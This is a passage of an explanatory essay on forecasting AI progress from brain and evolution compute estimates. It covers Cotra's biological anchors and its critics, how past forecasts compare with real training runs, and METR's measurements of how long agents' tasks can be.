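We can't use the model to tell how hard each step was, as Hanson explained with an analogy. Suppose people have one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and you hear only about those who succeed. One lock might take 100 hours on average and another a million years, but among the people who succeed, both would seem to take about a quarter of an hour. A single evolutionary step could therefore be astronomically unlikely, and we couldn't tell from the timing.

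Hard steps also tend to be evenly spaced, so there was probably no more than one in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Earlier hard steps may not matter to engineers. For example, engineers already have computers, so they don't need to reproduce the origin of life or of multicellular life. A lucky accident in the design of early neurons would matter more.

Erdil tried to estimate how much the total should be corrected for all this. He used Hanson's estimate that a civilisation able to spread through space arises on only about one planet in 10²⁰, after about six hard steps. Engineers would not have to simulate 10²⁰ planets, because one long run keeps the steps it has already completed and is therefore more useful than many short ones. By the formula above, making a run 10²⁰ times more likely to succeed requires making it about 2,000 times longer if there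 are six steps, or about five million times longer if there are three. Erdil concluded that the correction is probably no more than a factor of a million, which would raise Cotra's figure to at most 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

He also gave a reason for making no correction. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence arose in the past ten million years, and hard steps are typically 300 million years apart, then those abilities probably arose by ordinary evolution. This argument helps engineers only if they can already build something as capable as the apes of ten million years ago.

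Under self-sampling, the evidence moderately supports the second premise. It counts against many ways in which intelligence could have been hard to evolve, especially after nervous systems appeared, but it can't rule out one or two extremely unlikely events.

### Why engineers may need far less

Even if evolution's total is a safe upper limit, it may be much higher than necessary, because evolution was not directed at producing intelligence. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and in a dangerous environment an animal may die before it benefits from its extra learning ability. Much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as immune defences and parasites' ways of evading them. Evolution also keeps repeating mutations that have always been lethal.

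Engineers could avoid much of this waste. Cotra points out that the size of an animal population depends on the available food and space, not on how many animals an efficient search would need. Whether an animal has offspring also depends heavily on chance, while engineers can design tests that measure the skills they want. Such a test might take far less computation than simulating an animal's brain for its whole life, and could use a much simpler world than the one our ancestors lived in. Shulman and Bostrom thought that savings like these could plausibly reduce the total by many orders of magnitude, but they could not say whether the reduction would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

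Gradient descent saves more computation, because each trial provides much more information than a count of offspring. Cotra calculated that a person would take about 100 lifetimes to read the 300 billion tokens used to train the language model GPT-3. For each lifetime's worth of text, training compared about three billion predictions with the actual next tokens and used the errors to adjust the model's weights.

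This advantage is smaller for skills that take a long time to show results. In a strategy game such as *StarCraft*, a program can practise its reflexes continuously, but it learns whether its overall plan worked only once per game. If an AI system has to learn how to master a new profession over several months, each full trial takes that long, so feedback becomes sparse again, as it was for evolution. When she wrote the report, Cotra was very uncertain whether such long trials would account for most of the computation used in training or whether skills learned from quick feedback would transfer to longer tasks.

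Existing programs show that engineers don't have to match evolution's computation for every ability. AlphaStar, which plays *StarCraft*, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Together, all the nervous systems in Cotra's estimate perform that much computation in a hundredth of a second. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to an estimate that Ahuja and Schmidt cite, which those nervous systems would perform in about two seconds. If engineers were only as efficient as natural selection, neither program should be able to do more than the first animals with neurons. This is strong evidence against using evolution's total as a best guess, but weaker evidence about abilities that these programs lack. Cotra gave evolution's total only a 10 per cent weight in her forecast.

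### Copying what evolution found

Language models have another advantage that makes the comparison with evolution misleading. They learn from text written by people whose brains evolution had already produced. A calculus textbook contains what mathematicians worked out over centuries. A model that learns from it doesn't have to repeat that work, or the evolution of brains capable of doing it.

Cotra describes how a company might use human data to automate its customer service. It would first train a model on internet text to write sensible English, then train it to predict what staff said in recorded calls, and finally improve it using ratings from customers or supervisors. At each stage, people supply information that would otherwise have to come from a much longer search. The staff have already learned what calms an angry caller, and the customers can recognise a good answer because they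 have human brains.

Training such a model is therefore only part of the computation that produced its abilities. Evolution, childhood learning and human culture did the rest, which the figure of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 leaves out. Engineers can ignore this omission because they can use the results without repeating the computation. But it matters if someone treats the small amount of training compute as proof that intelligence is easy to find from nothing.

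Programs that must discover good strategies without human examples, such as AlphaGo Zero, are a better test of that. But AlphaGo Zero had two advantages that evolution lacked. Go's rules are simple enough to simulate with very little computation, and every game ends with a clear winner.

Human data also has gaps. People have written far more about physics than about how they keep their balance or judge how hard to grip an egg, because they do these things without being able to explain them. Recordings of people's movements can fill part of the gap. It might be possible to copy the brain's inherited design, but Cotra doubted that researchers could do this soon, because they would have to understand how a genome builds a brain or find a method that works just as well. Where engineers have neither human examples nor a design to copy, they have to search for a solution, and how much computation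 the search takes depends on how much they need to test each attempt.

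## Did brain-based estimates predict the progress of AI?

Forecasters have used estimates of the brain's computation to predict when human-level AI will arrive since the 1970s. Early forecasters estimated when a computer fast enough to run a program like the brain would become affordable. In 2020, Cotra instead estimated when someone could afford to train such a program, and arrived at a date near 2050. She predicted the growth in computing power fairly well, but many forecasters now think her date is too late, mainly because algorithms have improved much faster than she assumed.

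### Waiting for the hardware

Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) describes how his forecasts changed over thirty years. In the early 1970s he compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits, and concluded that a machine would need about 10¹² operations per second. AI researchers' computers performed about 10⁶. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

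| Date of forecast | Operations per second needed | When the hardware would exist |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | In about 20 years, with as much effort as weapons laboratories make |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | By about 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | By about 2030, for $1,000 |

His 1978 article *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* was more hopeful, suggesting that machines might equal people "perhaps by the next decade". The predicted dates kept getting later, but the first two assumed huge projects that never took place. AI researchers' computers also stayed at about 10⁶ operations per second until around 1990, so these early misses are weak evidence about whether faster hardware leads to better AI.

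Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, argued that AI performance improves as computers get faster. A vision program running at 1 million instructions per second (MIPS) could follow a white line, and one running at 100 MIPS could follow a road. Programs that read printed text relied on hand-built rules at 10 MIPS, but above 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. He estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS, which he expected cheap machines to reach in the 2020s. He thought the machines had to be cheap because nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to do what any person can do.

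Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no separate evidence for that fraction, so a figure for the brain ten times higher or lower could have passed the same check.

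Kurzweil reasoned similarly from an estimate of 10¹⁶ calculations per second for the brain. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted that $1,000 would buy this much computing power around 2023. He relied on a trend he described in Scientific American's *Merging of mind and machine*, that the speed available at a given price doubled every three years in the early twentieth century and every year by its end. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he expected computers to pass the Turing test, which asks whether a machine can converse like a person, by the end of the 2020s. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he acknowledged that the software was more controversial than the hardware. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence* (1998) also started from the brain's processing power, and argued that superhuman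 AI would arrive in the first third of this century.

Kurzweil's hardware forecast was too optimistic. In 2020 a V100 chip cost about $10,000 and performed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 10¹³ FLOP/s for $1,000. The price of computing would have had to fall a thousandfold in three years for his forecast to come true on time. Moravec's forecast required only a tenfold fall by 2030, if one instruction counts as roughly one FLOP.

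Both men's dates for AI may still turn out to be about right, since language models can already hold convincing conversations. But matching the brain's estimated speed wasn't enough to produce human-level AI. Supercomputers passed Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ in the mid-2000s, but nobody had a program that could use them to do what people do. Progress came later, when companies trained large networks in data centres.

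Moravec had partly foreseen this. He imagined factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's, that would process large training sets so that makers could copy the results into many robots. Such a computer would perform 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 3 × 10²⁴ in a year. That is slightly more than Google used to train its 2022 language model PaLM. But he didn't estimate how long training would take, so his predicted date depended only on the computation needed to run a brain.

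### From running a brain to training a model

Cotra put the cost of training at the centre of her forecast. She used six biological anchors, which are quantities from biology that serve as guesses at the computation needed to train transformative AI. Each anchor gives the FLOP that training would take with the algorithms of 2020. The highest is evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP, and the lowest comes from a single human lifetime. She assumed that a person takes about 32 years, or a billion seconds, to become fully productive:

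10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

This is only ten times what AlphaStar used, and she thought it was too low for machines. AlphaStar was trained on *StarCraft* for the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes, and OpenAI's program for the game *Dota* was trained for 200 lifetimes. Engineers might also have to make up for any knowledge that babies inherit. She therefore multiplied the total by 1,000, a factor she called somewhat arbitrary, which gave a median of 10²⁷ FLOP.

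Training AlphaStar cost only about $1 million, so if that much computation or a little more were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already. She therefore ruled out values below 10²³ FLOP and lowered the probability of values up to 10²⁷, which raised the median to 10²⁸.

This argument looks weaker in hindsight. Companies have since trained models across most of that range, and these proved far more useful than anything available in 2020. Their absence that year was therefore poor evidence about what they could do.

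### Scaling up neural networks

Three of the anchors start from the computation needed to run a brain and work out what it would take to train a neural network of similar power. Together they carry most of the weight in the forecast. The formula is:

training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per sample × number of samples

Each second here is a "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, such as three or four words of text.

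**Model size.** Cotra assumed that a transformative model would perform 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central estimate for the brain. Networks typically perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and she expected this model to run between once every ten seconds and ten times a second. These assumptions give 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters, with a central value of 3 × 10¹⁴.

**Number of samples.** Larger networks need more samples to learn from. In her central case, the number of samples grows as the 0.8th power of the number of parameters, so a network ten times larger needs about six times as many. A network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs about 10¹³ samples.

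The **length of each sample**, or effective horizon, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. One word can be enough when the model is predicting text, but if it has to manage a project, the result may not be clear for months.

With a horizon of 32 seconds, the calculation is:

10¹⁶ × 32 × 10¹³ ≈ 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP

Cotra's own median for short horizons is 10³¹, probably because she combined whole ranges of possible values and not just the central ones.

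The horizon was her biggest source of uncertainty, since she considered anything from one second to 32 years possible. The right value depends largely on whether skills learned from quick feedback transfer to longer tasks.

She used a simple model to show how much depends on this. In the model, some share of the training samples goes to the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on up to skills that take 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80 per cent and 4.4 years if it is 20 per cent.

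### The genome and the weights

The genome anchor also uses a model that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, but assumes that training has to set only about 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, as many as the human genome has bytes. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes, a much smaller search than one through every possible brain. The samples average about five years because the anchor assumes that the model needs an ability that evolution took generations to select for. The median estimate is 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

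Cotra doubted that engineers could soon build a network like this, since each parameter would have to control millions of operations at a time. She also tested the idea on mice, whose genomes are about the same size as ours. By the same reasoning, a model about a tenth the size of a mouse's brain should be able to learn how to pick up new video games, using one hour-long sample per parameter:

10¹¹ FLOP/s × 3,600 seconds × 7.5 × 10⁸ samples ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

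This would have cost about $2.25 million in 2020. Researchers could afford that and had tried various ways to train programs that learn new games quickly, but none had worked. She took this failure as substantial evidence against the anchor.

The table shows her medians and the weight she gave each anchor.

| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5 per cent |
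| Neural network, short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10³¹ | 20 per cent |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10 per cent |
| Neural network, medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30 per cent |
| Neural network, long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10³⁸ | 15 per cent |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10 per cent |
| None of these is enough | More than evolution | 10 per cent |

The weights are personal judgements, and the method of combining the anchors is also open to dispute. A weighted average treats the anchors as rival answers, one of which is roughly right. Treating them as separate measurements of the same quantity would give more weight to the precise ones and produce a narrower range. David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, and his main criticism in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* was of the "ecumenical" weighted average.

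### From FLOP to a date

About half of the total weight lies below the middle of the medium-horizon anchor, so a rough central estimate for training is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, estimated that training a brain-sized model on long tasks would cost about a million trillion dollars, far more than all the world's wealth.

Cotra expected three trends to close the gap. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* summarises them:

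- Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit.
- The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, until it was a million times cheaper.
- From 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP.

A rough version of the calculation starts from AlphaStar, which got 10²³ FLOP for about $1 million, or 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. By 2025 each dollar should buy four times as much. Cotra expected the largest run that year to cost about $1 billion:

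10⁹ dollars × 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Algorithms would also have become about four times more efficient, so this run would be equivalent to one of 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP using 2020 algorithms. Forecasters call this figure effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. The central requirement is still about 20 million times higher. Together, the three trends multiply effective compute by 2.4 to 2.6 each year, which would close the gap in about 18 years, by 2043.

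Cotra's full model gave a median date of 2052 for transformative AI, partly because all three trends slow as they approach their limits. She rounded this to 2050. The model gave about an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI before 2030 and 78 per cent before 2100.

### What real training runs have used

The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 5,000-fold since AlphaStar, based on Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4.

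| Model | Year | Training FLOP | Compared with one human lifetime (10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 2019 | 10²³ | 0.1 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |

Grok 4's total training computation is close to the 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Cotra's assumptions imply for 2025. One training run can't confirm each assumption separately, but it suggests that together they predicted the growth in raw computation well.

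Training PaLM took more computation than a human brain performs in 32 years, if the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Training Grok 4 took more than the 32-year total even at the top of Carlsmith's range, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which gives 10²⁶ FLOP. So the methods used to train these models did not produce everything a person can do, even with a human lifetime's worth of computation. This counts against the idea that engineers' methods learn as efficiently as children do. Grok 4's training took 500 times the 32-year total at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but a FLOP count measures the work done in training, so the model has not necessarily learned 500 times as much as a person.

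Passing 10²⁴ FLOP also doesn't refute Cotra's lifetime anchor, because she had already raised its median to 10²⁸ FLOP and was assuming 2020 algorithms. At her assumed rate of algorithmic progress, Grok 4's training would be equivalent to about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is below that median. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, as some newer estimates suggest, it would be equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP, which is above the median but only about a hundredth of the figure for short horizons.

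### Can a brain tell us anything about a machine?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach in 2021. He argued that brains and machines use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs tells us little about how much the other needs. The training figures give this some support, since AlphaStar needed thousands of lifetimes of practice to learn one game. Cotra allowed for such differences by multiplying her estimates by 10 or 1,000, factors that were themselves guesses.

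Yudkowsky also thought forecasts like this had a poor record. As Scott Alexander paraphrases him in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, when human-level AI is two years away, a new biological estimate will still put it 30 years away. Moravec's 1998 forecast and Cotra's both fit this pattern. In Alexander's version of the exchange, Cotra answers that her method would also have given a date near 2050 if someone had used it in earlier years, so the predicted date would not have kept moving later.

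In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky said that most of the criticism concerns assumptions the report explicitly doesn't make about how transformative AI will be developed. The calculation is for a hypothetical, enormous training run in which one model learns the hardest human tasks by trial and error. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed that this was unlikely. He expected many narrower systems to improve gradually and eventually automate much of science together.

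He thought the method was still useful for setting bounds. On Cotra's projections, people would be able to afford training runs about as large as anyone could imagine needing by 2060, and as much computation as evolution used by 2100. He therefore put the chance of transformative AI at 50 per cent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. For 2036 he gave at least 10 per cent, and said he would find it hard to understand an estimate below that or above 50 per cent.

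The bounds on how late AI might arrive answer part of Yudkowsky's objection, because a very large amount of computation might be enough even if machines use it inefficiently. Still, more computation might not make up for missing ideas. The bound on how early AI might arrive is weaker, because a better method could need far less computation than any of the anchors. That bound also depends on how quickly effective compute grows, which Cotra had studied much less closely than the anchors.

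### Which numbers mattered most?

The blogger nostalgebraist made this point about the model as a whole. As Alexander describes it in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (February 2026), nostalgebraist argued that the forecast mostly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, because people would then eventually be able to afford any amount of computation, even as much as evolution used. Alexander disagreed because the model still calculates when that will happen, but he accepted that one or two rough guesses could determine the result of a complicated model.

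Cotra spent most of her time estimating how much computation training would need. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that her estimates span more than 20 orders of magnitude, and that she spent relatively little time on prices, algorithms and spending. She acknowledged that she had studied algorithms least.

Cotra's main source on algorithms was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image classifiers, dating from 2012 to 2019, until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading program of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can directly improve a program's score on a simple benchmark but can't yet measure progress towards a transformative model.

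The table converts the various estimates of progress into yearly rates.

| Evidence | Time for the computation needed to halve | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019 (Hernandez and Brown) | 16 months | 1.7 times |
| Programs for solving mixed integer programming problems, 1996 to 2017 | 13 months | 1.9 times |
| Six areas of computing (a 2013 study by Grace, as Christiano summarised it) | 13 to 36 months | 1.3 to 1.9 times |
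| Cotra's assumption | 24 to 36 months | 1.3 to 1.4 times |
| Leading AI models (Epoch AI's figure, as Alexander reports it) | About 8 months | 3.0 times |

According to Alexander, later research found that the measured rate of progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, for which researchers had already found most of the simple improvements. Improving the best AI models is hard and leaves more room for progress. If the rate depends this much on the task, the figure of 3.0 may not apply to every skill that a transformative model would need.

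### How the forecast has held up

Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the next few years. Alexander reports the results and also applies them to Cotra's forecast. In the table, the first figure for raw computation is the assumed total divided by the assumed gain from algorithms.

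| Yearly growth | Assumed | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Raw computation in the largest training runs | About 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and hardware prices, but they left out the growing length of training runs. The factor by which effective compute grew each year was three times what they had assumed. They underestimated annual growth by a factor of 2.3 for algorithms and 1.3 for raw computation, so algorithms explain about three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

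The assumed total of 3.6 is higher than the 2.4 to 2.6 implied by Cotra's own trends after 2025, perhaps because she expected spending to rise faster before then. If so, her longer-term forecast was even further below Epoch AI's figure than the table shows.

A simple calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. In 2020 the largest training runs used about 10²³ FLOP, and the central requirement was 3 × 10³⁴, about 11.5 orders of magnitude more:

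At 3.6 times a year: 11.5 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 21 years, or 2041

At 10.7 times a year: 11.5 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 11 years, or 2031

When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, he got a date of 2030. These dates assume that growth continues at the same rate, and Crox's figures are partly projections. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year until 2036, it would pass even the long-horizon anchor. That would undermine Karnofsky's reason for doubting that transformative AI was more likely than not by then.

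In 2022, Cotra had already moved her own median forecast to 2040. Alexander says most discussion now centres on dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra's model gave less than a 10 per cent chance of a date as early as the current median. The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn had warned that the model was overconfident because it used single values for hardware prices and algorithmic progress instead of ranges.

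Yudkowsky's record is also mixed. He expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant, and Alexander thinks this hasn't happened. The biggest change since 2020 has been models that use more computation while working on an answer, but Alexander doesn't think this is different enough to count. Yudkowsky also argued, however, that AI would arrive before 2050 because either existing methods would succeed sooner or someone would invent better ones. So far, the first possibility looks closer to what has happened.

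Rapid growth also makes errors in the brain estimate matter less. In Cotra's neural network anchors, a tenfold increase in the model's running computation raises total training computation about a hundredfold, because a larger model also needs more samples. Carlsmith's range extends a hundredfold either side of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the training requirement could be about 10,000 times higher or lower. That would move the date by about ten years at 2.5-fold growth a year, but by only four years at 10.7-fold growth.

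Alexander also finds that the forecast hardly changes if he keeps only the medium-horizon anchor. He thinks a horizon of seconds is too short, because AI agents can already complete tasks that take people hours, and that a horizon of years is probably too long. But the time a person needs for a task isn't the same as the length of a training sample. A model can learn long tasks partly by predicting one word at a time, which would favour Cotra's shorter horizons.

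Five years of data show that the growth rates were wrong, but not whether 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is the right requirement. Testing that figure would require a transformative model with measurable training computation. If many systems transform the world together, as Karnofsky expects, there may be no single training run to compare with the anchors.

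## Is computation what limits autonomous machines?

An autonomous machine can carry out a task of many steps without a person guiding each one. It may be a robot or a program, such as an agent that writes and tests software. More computation has made both more capable, but other things limit them too. Software agents do much better when a program can check their work, and robots have had too little varied experience of handling objects.

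### What would count as evidence

If computation is the limit, adding more of it should produce the missing behaviour while the algorithm, the data and the machine's body stay the same. A machine that fails at what an animal does, despite having more FLOP/s than the animal is estimated to use, would be evidence against this. So would a machine that improves while its computation stays fixed.

A robot with a fast computer is not limited by the computation available to run its program, but it may still lack a good program because nobody has used enough computation to train one.

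A machine can also have several limits at once, so it helps to compare the gains from doubling each input while holding the others fixed. If doubling the data raises a robot's success rate from 50 to 60 per cent, and doubling the size of its model raises it from 50 to 58 per cent, neither is the only bottleneck.

Such measurements are rare because developers usually change many things together. A new language model tends to be trained with more computation, better data and better algorithms than the last one. Even in a controlled experiment, a larger model needs more arithmetic to learn from the same data.

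### Four views of the limit

Moravec thought that the pace of progress depended on computing power, and his evidence was that vision programs improved as computers got faster. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding it for success), argued more broadly in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision kept trying to build human knowledge into their programs, he wrote, but general methods of search and learning overtook those programs as computation got cheaper. Language models fit this pattern well. Astral Codex Ten credits the improvement in AI since 2020 mainly to giant data centres.

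Other researchers think better algorithms matter more. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about AI safety, argues that a programmer who understood how the brain learns could write a program that does the same job without copying each neuron. Such a program might need far less hardware than estimates based on synapse counts. Yann LeCun argues that predicting the next word is a poor way to learn how the physical world works. He wants machines to learn a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions. The model would predict an abstract summary of a scene rather than every pixel. The best evidence for this side is that Grok 4 can't do everything a person can, although its training used more computation than the estimates for a human lifetime.

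The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued since the 1980s that intelligence depends on physical interaction with the world. In 2025 he predicted that humanoid robots wouldn't become dexterous by learning from videos, because videos don't record touch. Many robotics researchers now think the shortage of data is the main problem. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), Xiaomi's paper on a robot model, says that people usually collect data by operating robots remotely, which is slow and expensive and tends to cover only a few tasks and places. *Physical AI* (2026), a review, points out that a count of training FLOP leaves out the robots' time, the human operators and the work of putting everything back for the next attempt.

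Hardware can also limit a machine in ways that FLOP/s doesn't measure. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a computer designed to fit inside a robot, has a peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 4-bit numbers, but it can read only 273 gigabytes per second from memory. A model with ten billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 10 gigabytes, so Thor can read all of it at most 27 times per second. If each reading produced only one token, Thor would use about 0.03 per cent of its peak speed. It can do more arithmetic per reading by processing many tokens together, such as all the parts of an image. Thor also draws up to 130 watts, over six times as much as a human brain, and the 56-gram drone from Delft could carry neither the computer nor a battery for it.

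### How long a task can an agent finish?

The best-known measurements of software agents come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's method, which rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may finish them much faster.

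To estimate the horizon, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of the human time. We can write the curve as:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of the same paper, found that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks about a fifth as long as the 50 per cent horizon, which makes b about 0.86. An agent with a ten-hour horizon would then complete 80 per cent of two-hour tasks and about 36 per cent of 20-hour tasks.

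Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these results:

| Model | Released | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling about every 4.7 months. The 2025 paper had found a doubling time of seven months since 2019. Even forecasters who expected fast progress underestimated it. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months the estimate for the newest model had reached 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called her forecasts for software "much too conservative".

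The latest figures are very uncertain, because the best agents can now complete most of METR's tasks. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR also had to guess how long people would need for many of the hardest tasks. After it added longer tasks in January, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks.

A more basic objection is that METR's tasks are unlike most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences that METR acknowledges. A program must be able to score each answer, which leaves out tasks that depend on judgement. The agents don't have to work with anyone else, they rarely have to ration a scarce resource, and their mistakes seldom do lasting damage. He also thinks METR timed too few people, many of them its own contacts.

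OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success rate on the company's own research tasks rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for those that take four to eight. In October, agents therefore succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people two or three hours, well below the 12 hours the benchmark gave for a model released in February.

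The gap is wider if the agent has to be reliable. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, succeeds at that rate on four-hour tasks. Part of the difference arises because METR measures task length by timing programmers who are new to a project, and someone who already knows it may work up to ten times as fast. Naam's figure for OpenAI also depends on his own adjustment for impossible tasks and faulty tools.

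### What made agents better?

At Epoch AI's rate of 10.7 times a year, effective compute would have grown about a thousandfold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. That is consistent with computation driving the progress, but developers also changed their methods in that time. Besides training larger models on more text, they began using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and letting models work through a problem at length before answering.

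Public evidence doesn't show how much each change contributed. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the switch to models that reason at length was worth as much as a tenfold increase in training on text, though these models take much more computation to run. At Epoch AI's rate, effective compute grows about tenfold in a year.

The gains from reinforcement learning may soon depend more on the size of the total training budget. If reinforcement learning uses 1 per cent of a company's training computation, the company can expand it tenfold by moving another 9 per cent from elsewhere. Once it uses half, a tenfold expansion requires a total budget at least five times as large. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicts that growth in the length of tasks AI can complete will slow in 2026 or 2027.

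Reinforcement learning also needs a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented new METR tests with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress on coding continued exponentially, but models were weaker where success depends on judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A company can't easily fix this by adding computation, because a program that generates a million research ideas still needs a way to find the good ones.

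One experiment comes closer to comparing models on an equal budget. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each in computing and operating costs to improve on an already fast record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up when checked, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1 and 1.5 per cent faster. METR roughly estimates that people need about $2,500 worth of work for each 1 per cent. So $10,000 of computation couldn't make up for what the older models lacked, at least on this task. But the newer models may have been trained with more computation, so the result doesn't show that better algorithms made the difference.

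The speedrun is an example of progress without faster chips. In about two years, 82 improvements cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. But some of these improvements use the chip more efficiently rather than reduce the number of FLOP.

Progress at the AI company Anthropic raises the same question on a larger scale. METR studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and found that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as "confident" that faster growth in training computation didn't explain this. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from Anthropic using its own AI in research.

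This is evidence that progress can accelerate without training computation accelerating. But training computation was still growing, so the finding doesn't show what would have happened if it had stayed fixed. Anthropic also removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure from the public report. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

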